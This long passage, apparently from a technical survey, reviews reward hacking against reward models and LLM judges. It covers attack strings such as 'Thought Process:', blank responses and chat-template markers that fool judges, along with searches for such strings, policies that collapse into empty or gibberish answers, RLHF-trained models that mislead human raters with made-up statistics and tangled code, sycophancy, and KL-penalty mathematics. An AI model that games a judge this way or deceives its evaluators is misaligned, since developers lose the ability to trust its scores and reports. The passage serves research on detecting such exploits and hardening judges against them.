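Similar attacks on LLM judges go back to at least 2024. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise a judge's score for any text it was attached to. They built the phrase one word at a time. If δ₁ to δₗ are the words found so far, the next word is the one that maximizes

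average over texts x of score(x + δ₁ … δₗ + δ)

over every word δ in the vocabulary. Averaging over many texts favors phrases that don't depend on what the text says. For one of their two datasets, a collection of news summaries, they used only 40 summaries to find each phrase.

Raina and colleagues searched for the phrases on FlanT5-xl, a model with three billion parameters, then tried them on larger judges, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT. The phrases could make these judges give any text the maximum score, and a five-token phrase was enough to raise scores greatly. An attacker can therefore find an exploit on one model and use it on another without searching again.

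Judges that compared two texts resisted the phrases much better than judges that gave each text a score. This matters for a developer who wants to use an LLM judge as the source of reward, because scoring is the simpler design. Detecting the phrases by their perplexity also had some success. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gives to the tokens in a text, so it is high for text that the model would hardly ever write.

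In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same response to every instruction, so it cannot be answering any of them. It still achieved an 86.5% win rate, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an LLM judges responses to 805 instructions. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, two similar benchmarks. The researchers designed the response without using the benchmarks' instructions.

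Zhang and colleagues describe this response as structured gibberish that disrupts the judge's template. The policy cannot edit the developer's message around its response, but the judge processes the message and response as one text, so a response can affect how the judge handles the instructions.

The judges in both studies are old, and their exact scores are weak evidence about current judges, but researchers have continued to study the weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that superficial manipulations, some as short as a colon, cause false positives. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and concludes that LLM-based evaluation has significant vulnerabilities.

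### Why does random text score low and searched text high?

Random tokens almost always lost to GPT-5, while gibberish found by a search almost always won. This may seem odd, since one might expect a reward model that mishandles nonsense to give random nonsense a high score fairly often.

The single-token results suggest why random sampling misses high-scoring text. Only about twenty of the 256,000 Gemma tokens scored above 3.8 on the two-billion-parameter model, so a token picked at random has roughly a one in 12,000 chance of being among them. A search is better suited to finding these exceptions than random sampling, which mostly shows typical scores.

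The difference is much larger in longer text. Suppose that each of 20 tokens adds its own amount to the score, and that at each position the amounts for the 128,000 possible tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A random string's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points, because the positive and negative amounts mostly cancel. The best token at each position adds about 4.4 points, so the best string scores almost 90.

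Finding that string by random sampling would take around 10^102 attempts. But someone who tries every token at the first position, keeps the best and moves on to the next needs only

20 × 128,000 = 2,560,000

attempts. Raina and colleagues' search works in much the same way.

In real reward models, the effect of one token on the score depends on the other tokens, as the jump in score over the last 256 tokens of Zhang and colleagues' responses shows. A search that chooses one token at a time can therefore miss the highest-scoring string, but it only needs to find one that scores above a good answer. Reinforcement learning also works without testing every token at every position. It shifts probability toward whatever the higher-scoring responses contained, and with the scrambling in place, 770,000 scored responses were enough.

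A reward model's score for nonsense depends more on how the nonsense is put together than on the kind of text it contains. The programming command "assertNotNull" appears in gibberish that the Qwen reward model scored above GPT-5's answer, while a similar command, ".assertFalse", was at the very bottom of the three-billion-parameter model's list of one-token answers. These results come from different reward models and prompts, but the Llama reward model alone gave three kinds of nonsense average scores of −18.15, −3.42 and +43.78. A network that had learned to recognize nonsense would have given all three similarly low scores. Reward models are trained on people's choices between answers that are at least readable, so the training does little to lower the scores of the rare combinations that a search finds.

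## Which exploits has ordinary reinforcement learning found?

Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly seen ordinary reinforcement learning find exploits, even though it lacks the help that the searches for high-scoring nonsense had. Most of these exploits are either readable answers that look better than they are or empty or nearly empty responses, such as a two-word heading. A few imitate the headings and markers that surround the response in a judge's prompt.

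### Readable answers with inflated appeal

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained policies against an early version of it, some lightly and some hard. Light training produced summaries that people liked better. More training led to what researchers call overoptimization. People liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to people's choices.

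The reward model in the main experiments was nearly as accurate as people at judging small edits. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest version preferred the edited text 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. The gap was wider when the edit improved a summary by making it shorter. The reward model then preferred the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies did write longer summaries, but length did not explain most of their improvement. After a correction for length, people still preferred their summaries to human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, a drop of about five percentage points.

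*A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of the link between length and reward in RLHF, found that a policy wrote long responses of reduced quality when trained against a reward model fitted to upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Wen, Zhong and colleagues list this result among earlier cases in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Policies trained against judges that compare a response with a reference answer have instead learned to give responses of a few words or none.

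Another readable exploit is sycophancy, telling users what they already believe at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports it in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing against the reward models sometimes made responses more sycophantic and less truthful.

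*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests a narrower cause. It examined three collections of human preferences with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing was appropriate. A reward model fitted to such data would probably overrate agreement only on certain topics or with certain users, and a policy could exploit it only in those cases.

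### Wrong answers that convince people

Padding and flattery are fairly easy to spot once someone looks for them. Wen and colleagues studied a less visible effect, in which RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize.

The researchers trained two models, each with about seven billion parameters. They trained one to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, and the other to solve programming problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of such arguments and one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' responses. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

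The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge responses from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong responses that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
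| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more responses, depending on the task and reward, but the responses were hardly more likely to be correct. In the worst case, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

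The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, rather than for just a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

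The trained question-answering model made up convincing statistics and quoted selectively from the passage. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched answers partway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

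The raters approved these responses, so they count as exploits only by a more careful standard than the raters' own judgment. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from people who had worked without a time limit. A reward model that predicted hurried raters perfectly would still reward a convincing wrong answer, so making it better at predicting them wouldn't remove this kind of exploit.

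The exact rates are a poor guide to current assistants because both models were small even for 2024, and people with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors.

### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

Policies trained against LLM judges have found much cruder exploits. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed training run in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the responses of a seven-billion-parameter one. The judge received the question, the policy's response and a correct reference answer. Its task was only to compare the response's final answer with the reference and reply YES, which earned a reward of 1, if they matched, or NO if they didn't.

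During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model despite a small KL penalty. After training, the policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the other responses were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

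Training can easily reach this exploit. A model that explains its working often begins with a phrase like this, so the policy only has to end the response there. That requires one improbable token, whereas a particular 20-token string of gibberish requires 20. Whenever the judge approved an accidental early stop, the update would make early stops more likely.

The researchers tested 12 judges with ten "master keys", which are responses that contain no answer. They include a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word for "solution" in four languages. The researchers submitted each one as the response to every question in five collections, so any YES is a false positive. For eight of the judges, the table shows the average false-positive rate across all ten responses and five collections, and the highest rate for any one response on any one collection.

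| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the researchers' own judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

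The figures for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet show that the weakness wasn't limited to the judge in the collapsed run. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted a blank space as the solution to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. These three models are no longer current, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and judged well, but the rates rose at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's response. When they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve, the largest model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school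 problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-ended questions. The explanation is therefore at best incomplete.

Asking the judge to reason before deciding and taking the majority verdict of five attempts had mixed effects. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the average rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on the grade-school problems.

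To build a better judge, the researchers added 20,000 new responses, all labeled NO, to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. Each new response was the opening sentence of a solution written by GPT-4o mini. These sentences typically stated the quantity to find, such as the average of some donations, without working anything out. The researchers kept the ten test responses out of this data. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the combined set to produce Master-RM-7B. It agreed with human judgments about as well as Multi-sub RM, a judge that another team had trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 responses.

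The comparison with Multi-sub RM also shows that most of the robustness came from the original examples, which lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added openers lowered it further, to 0.1%. But these rates are for ten fixed responses, and a policy in training can try others. Even a simple search for phrases similar to the original ones found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as the solution to half of the grade-school problems.

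### Searching for strings that a policy might write

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search for such phrases. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has accepted the paper for 2026. Their method applies to judges that answer yes or no, where the verdict depends on the scores the judge gives to the two words as its next token:

F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge says no if F is positive and yes if it is negative. The search looks for short strings that make F negative even though they don't answer the question:

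1. The program gives the judge a question followed by a heading for the solution, and lists the 300 tokens that the judge considers most probable as a continuation.
2. It extends these candidates one token at a time, keeping the 200 most probable two-token strings, then 100 of three tokens, and so on down to five strings of seven tokens.
3. It puts each candidate into the full judging prompt as the response, and keeps the ones that make F negative.

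The candidates resemble text that a policy might write because they come from a language model's own predictions. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, using the most natural string in each collection for each question. Their strings had perplexities of 1 to 100. Strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search method that Christian and colleagues used on a reward model, had perplexities of 10^6 to 10^8.

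A three-token string with a perplexity of p has a probability of p^−3, which is one in a thousand for a perplexity of 10, one in a million for 100 and 10^−21 for 10^7. Li and colleagues' training runs each sampled 8,000 responses. In a run of that size, about eight responses would start with a given string whose perplexity is 10, and probably none would start with one whose perplexity is 100. A short run can therefore fail to sample even a fairly natural exploit.

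In the replacement test, one of two they ran, Li and colleagues used the string as the whole response, as *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* did. They tried six general-purpose judges on four collections of problems, and the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems in 22 of the 24 combinations.

The success rate counts a problem if at least one string in the collection works on it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge on MATH, the collection's 936 strings reach a rate of 99.85%. The most effective string worked on 32.7% of the problems, and the top ten together worked on 61.5%. The ten hand-picked responses from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* worked on 68.0%, more than the search's top ten, so for this judge and collection the search's higher overall rate came from its larger number of strings.

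In the appending test, the response states a wrong answer in a short sentence and ends with one of the strings, which is more like what a policy would write. The strings worked much less often in this test. Omni-Judge, a Llama-based judge built for mathematics, accepted the wrong answer with at least one string on 58.1% of the problems, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 27.5%. The rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for two judges that other teams had fine-tuned for such work. Without an added string, no judge accepted more than 2% of the wrong answers.

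### Strings that imitate the judge's template

Many of the strings that fool Omni-Judge contain the chat-template marker that opens an assistant's turn, sometimes followed by "YES". The judge's prompt may then read as though the judge had already given its verdict.

Li and colleagues repeated the replacement test without strings that contained a special token, the name of a speaker's role, a heading such as "answer" or a verdict word, to see how much depended on such tricks. They used strings discovered on other families of models. The false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, a judge with 30 billion parameters. Ordinary text was enough to get false positives from Qwen3-30B. The string "Okay," by itself passed as a correct solution to 85% of the MATH problems.

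A decoding program that drops special tokens, as many do, would therefore keep many of the strings that work on Omni-Judge from reaching it. It would do little to protect Qwen3-30B. When Li and colleagues removed special tokens and standardized the spacing in that judge's input, the rate went from 96% to 97%.

### Training with no attack string supplied

Neither test shows what a policy would find by itself. Li and colleagues therefore trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They gave the policy none of the strings. They used GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same problem, much like the update described earlier. In each run, the policy wrote four responses to each of four problems per step for 500 steps, or 8,000 responses in total.

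Li and colleagues repeated the run ten times with different random seeds. A separate program checked whether each response contained the reference answer. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 responses that failed this check.

Five of the ten runs collapsed. In one of them, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, and then its responses quickly became shorter. At step 167, it answered a question about a number with 16 divisors by repeating the programming term "AuthProvider" more than 30 times. By step 170, its responses were empty. The judge approved both kinds of response.

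On GSM8K, the collection of grade-school problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across the 20 runs on both collections, the judge approved 13,190 wrong responses, of which 11,594 (88%) were empty. Only about 2% imitated a chat template. On MATH, 33 responses repeated the heading of an assistant's turn, and on GSM8K somewhat more than 200 resembled the instruction "You are a helpful assistant".

These shares depend heavily on a few bad runs. A single GSM8K run accounts for 5,629 of the wrong responses, or 43%. The automatic check can also mark a correct answer wrong if it is written in an unexpected form.

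The researchers repeated the runs with a hardened judge, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were attack strings, ordinary wrong answers and attack strings inside plausible solutions. None of the 20 runs collapsed. On MATH, the judge approved an average of 42 wrong responses per run, down from 655. Across both collections, it approved only 74 empty responses.

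Some policies ended up writing little or nothing even without a reward for it. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, responses averaged fewer than 30 words by the end. One GSM8K run ended with empty responses, although the hardened judge approved only 68 wrong responses in the whole run. Unstable training may therefore produce some empty responses by itself. If so, the original judge mistakenly rewarded a failure that had already begun.

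A larger policy exploited the original judge less. Three MATH runs with a seven-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for a collapse, and on average 85% of the responses that the judge approved were correct. A policy that can solve more of the problems can earn more reward with correct answers, so it has less to gain from an exploit.

Hardening Omni-Judge was more difficult. After fine-tuning on randomly chosen attack strings, it still accepted strings from other model families 32.3% of the time, slightly more than the original 30.4%. When Li and colleagues sorted the same strings into nine kinds and drew equally from each, the rate fell to 10.0%. A new search then found 3,954 new strings, which succeeded 12.3% of the time. These also succeeded 10.3% of the time on the hardened Qwen3-30B, compared with only 0.4% for strings held back from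 the original search.

### Why tests on fixed strings were a poor guide to training

Li and colleagues also trained policies against Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning before deciding. For both judges, the training results were the opposite of what the replacement test would suggest.

| Judge (before any hardening) | Replacement test, MATH | Appending test, MATH | Training runs that collapsed |
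|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 20.0% | 5 of 10 on MATH |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | 41.0% | None |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | – | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge did worse than Qwen3-30B in the appending test, but the half-billion-parameter policy never found its weakness. The template markers that fool Omni-Judge would have earned reward, but the policy never wrote them or anything close enough for training to find them. Omni-Judge rejected the empty, garbled and ordinary wrong responses that the policy did write.

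On MATH, General-Verifier rejected every string the search had found, yet it wrongly approved about half of the 8,000 responses in each training run. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier filled in an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the response. The search looked for short phrases, so it was not designed to find this error.

The two papers also report different results for General-Verifier. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that it accepted a blank space for 66.8% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues report a rate of zero for the same ten responses combined. For Omni-Judge, the corresponding figures are 49.4% and 0.01%. The two teams may have run the judges differently. Because the results differ so much, a low rate in one of these tests is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

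### How much do these exploits depend on the freedom to write anything?

These policies found several exploits that reached the judge and earned reward, though nobody had given them any. This supports the premise that training works as a search for high scores. The search mostly covered text that language models already write, or small departures from it, such as an answer that stops after its first two words.

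Most of these exploits also need little of the freedom that a policy has and a physical agent lacks. A robot can stand still, much as a policy can write nothing. A student in an exam can write "Thought process:" and stop, pad an essay or argue confidently for a wrong answer. The repeated "AuthProvider" and the imitated template markers are closer to the arbitrary inputs of an input-space attacker, but they were a small minority of the false positives in Li and colleagues' runs. The training results are therefore much better evidence that policies exploit errors in their rewards than that they can do so because there is no physical barrier.

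Published cases may also misrepresent which exploits are common. A developer who reads a few responses will quickly notice gibberish or a policy that answers every question with "Thought Process:", so gibberish is probably as rare as these reports suggest. Convincing wrong answers are much harder to notice. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human evaluation to measure them in two small models, and they warn that developers who spot-check responses can be misled just as the evaluators were.

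## Can a penalty for leaving the original model replace the missing physical barrier?

Li and colleagues' policy could have written the template markers that fool Omni-Judge, but they were too rare for training to sample. Many developers add a KL penalty as a second limit, which reduces the net reward for outputs that the original model would rarely produce. A physical obstacle would rule out an input whatever its score, but these limits only make an exploit less likely or less rewarding. Their protection therefore depends on how rare the exploit is, how highly it scores, and how large the penalty is.

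### How rare can an exploit be before training misses it?

Training is likely to find an improbable exploit only if partial versions of it also raise the score, as with the responses full of compliments. Suppose an exploit is a string of seven tokens, each with a probability of 1% after the ones before it. The whole string has a probability of 10^−14, so finding it by chance would take about 100 trillion samples on average. A run that samples 770,000 responses, the number Zhang and colleagues used, has about a one in 130 million chance of including it. But if the score rises with each correct token, the policy can find the tokens one at a time. Each turns up about once in 100 responses, so finding all seven takes roughly 700 samples, plus those needed to reinforce each step.

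Training can also raise the probability of a string it has never sampled, because every response depends on the same parameters. For example, rewarding short answers to algebra questions may make short answers to history questions more likely. But there is no reason to expect this side effect to make one particular string of gibberish more likely.

Best-of-n sampling, an alternative to reinforcement learning, has a stricter limit. It samples n responses from the unchanged reference model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Because it can pick only a response it sampled, it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, since each batch comes from a policy that training on earlier batches has changed.

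### Deriving the best policy under the penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Training with the penalty maximizes

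average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weight β is the number of reward points the policy loses per nat of divergence from the original model. According to Lambert, standard RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

A short calculation gives the best possible policy. Leaving out the prompt x, the objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

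The expression in the last denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.

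The optimum depends on the reward r and the penalty coefficient β only through their ratio, r/β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### When does an exploit take over?

Suppose an exploit has probability p under the reference model and scores Δ points more than the ordinary responses, which all score the same. Each ordinary response is also improbable by itself, but together they have a probability of 1 − p. At the optimum, the odds of the exploit against all of them are

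(p / (1 − p)) × e^(Δ/β)

When p is small, these odds exceed one if

Δ > β × (−log p)

The penalty for the exploit is −log p nats, which equals L × log P for a string of L tokens with perplexity P.

The table applies this to two invented exploits. It sets Δ to 26.3 points, the margin by which the strongest gibberish attack outscored GPT-5's answers. The perplexities come from Li and colleagues' measurements, which were up to 100 for strings similar to a model's own text and at least a million for strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. No string is known to combine that margin with either perplexity.

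| Illustrative exploit | Cost | Takes over if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens, perplexity 100 | 32.2 nats | 0.82 |
| 20 tokens, perplexity 10^6 | 276 nats | 0.095 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy almost always produces the first exploit and produces the second with a probability of about 10^−97. The penalty blocks noise far better than it blocks plausible text. Length explains part of the difference, but even seven tokens of the noise would need a β below 0.27.

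The change is also abrupt. The first exploit makes up about 5% of the optimal policy's responses at β = 0.9 and 99.5% at β = 0.7. A developer who lowers the penalty slightly to speed up learning could trigger this jump without seeing any sign of it in earlier runs.

Training may never reach the optimum, however. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the exploit, but the exploit is the same kind of seven-token string that a run of 770,000 samples would almost certainly not include.

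The calculation also treats each exploit as a single string, although p should be the combined probability of all the strings that work. There are about 10^102 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nobody knows what fraction of them are exploits, but if one in 10^20 were, each with a perplexity of a million, their combined probability would be 10^−38. The KL divergence needed to produce them would fall from 276 to 87 nats, and they would dominate the model's output if β were below 0.30.

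Longer responses can incur a larger penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' work, responses could run to 2,048 tokens, which at a perplexity of a million would mean a penalty of about 28,000 nats. The actual penalty would probably be much lower, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models predict repetition easily.

A readable exploit can incur a very small penalty. Suppose the reference model already repeats a popular misconception in 20% of its answers to some question, and the reward model overrates that answer by half a point. A policy that always repeated the misconception would diverge from the reference model by 1.6 nats, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy repeats it 97% of the time. The penalty discourages text that is improbable under the reference model, but false claims, invented citations and persuasive bad arguments often aren't improbable, because the human writing it was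 trained on contains many of them. Threatening the annotator would incur a much larger penalty, because the reference model would hardly ever do so.

A judge that awards only 0 or 1 limits Δ to one point. Suppose the reference model stops after an empty opener in one answer out of 10,000, and the judge accepts 90% of these answers but only half of ordinary ones. Always stopping after the opener would then gain 0.4 points over ordinary answers, with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference model, so these answers come to dominate only if β is below 0.043. The run that collapsed into "Thought Process:" had only a small penalty.

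### How far can a policy move before it gets worse?

This question is expensive to study with human judges because it requires their judgments at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model with six billion parameters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

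They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL and the reference model's average gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the reference model's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1.

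Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The other formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence from the original model as one with 1.2 billion.

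Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter behavior. A limit of ten nats therefore restricts the two methods by different amounts.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, changing the penalty coefficient β did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given KL distance from the original model. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping the run early would have done. At the same distance, penalized policies got higher proxy scores, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

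*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained against an ordinary proxy did much better with the penalty than without it. Both this finding and the one it seems to contradict can be true, because a run without a penalty goes past the peak unless someone stops it. A penalty that works like early stopping can therefore still greatly improve the final model.

A gold reward model also makes errors. If an exploit raises both the proxy score and the gold score, the experiment records it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues mention that correlated errors might make their setup unrepresentative, and they didn't expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a proxy.

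### Later measurements

The same rise and fall appears when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to such policies, using GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

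In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They studied how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

In their mathematical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction q of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever the method, a policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most

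σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

Even in the most generous case, q = 1, the limit set by the data rises only from 3.8σ with 600 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000. With 300,000 comparisons, KL beyond about 13 nats cannot raise the limit. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experiments supported the formula. As M increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, but √log M fitted better in tests on the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the gold model's labels.

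Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a reference model, without training any policies. They then either took the best of n or reweighted the responses by e^(r/β), which approximates the KL optimum. A reweighted pool of 8,192 responses can be at most 9.0 nats from the original pool. An exploit that takes 32 nats to reach would almost certainly not be among the samples, so the study is much better evidence about ordinary overoptimization than about rare strings.

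### Can the penalty fail completely?

A simple calculation explains the square roots in these results. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, multiplying the probabilities by e^(r/β) raises the average score by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference model. The gain is therefore σ × √(2 × KL).

Now write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. If V and X are independent and normal, the true value receives the share

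Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

of the gain in U. Errors waste part of the effort, but V keeps rising, as Gao and colleagues also note. The fall in their curves must come from something else.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result can be far worse if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does in a power law. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

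They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL limit, however small, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. If the true value is light-tailed, its average gain must shrink to zero as the KL does. The policy can then have a very high measured reward and be no more useful than the reference model.

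The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Pick the reward gain c that the policy should achieve, and a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the combined probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
3. Scale down all other responses equally to make room.

If responses with a reward of at least t have a combined probability of c/t, they add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. If their combined probability under the original model was s, the penalty is approximately (c/t) × log((c/t)/s).

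Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds a threshold t with probability t^−3, which is 10^−18 when t is one million. A new policy produces a response above that threshold once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward is at least ten points higher, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^−t, the same change would give a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising t further while keeping the ten-point gain wouldn't reduce it.

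If the reward has a heavy upper tail, the sum Z in the earlier formula is infinite, so no optimal policy exists. The penalty can't stop the reward from growing, whatever the value of β.

This proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, the reference model produces the extreme responses once in 10^18 samples, so training would need intermediate steps to reach them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also acknowledge that a reward model with a finite number of inputs can't strictly be heavy-tailed, so the theorem applies only as an approximation over the range of scores the reward model can give.

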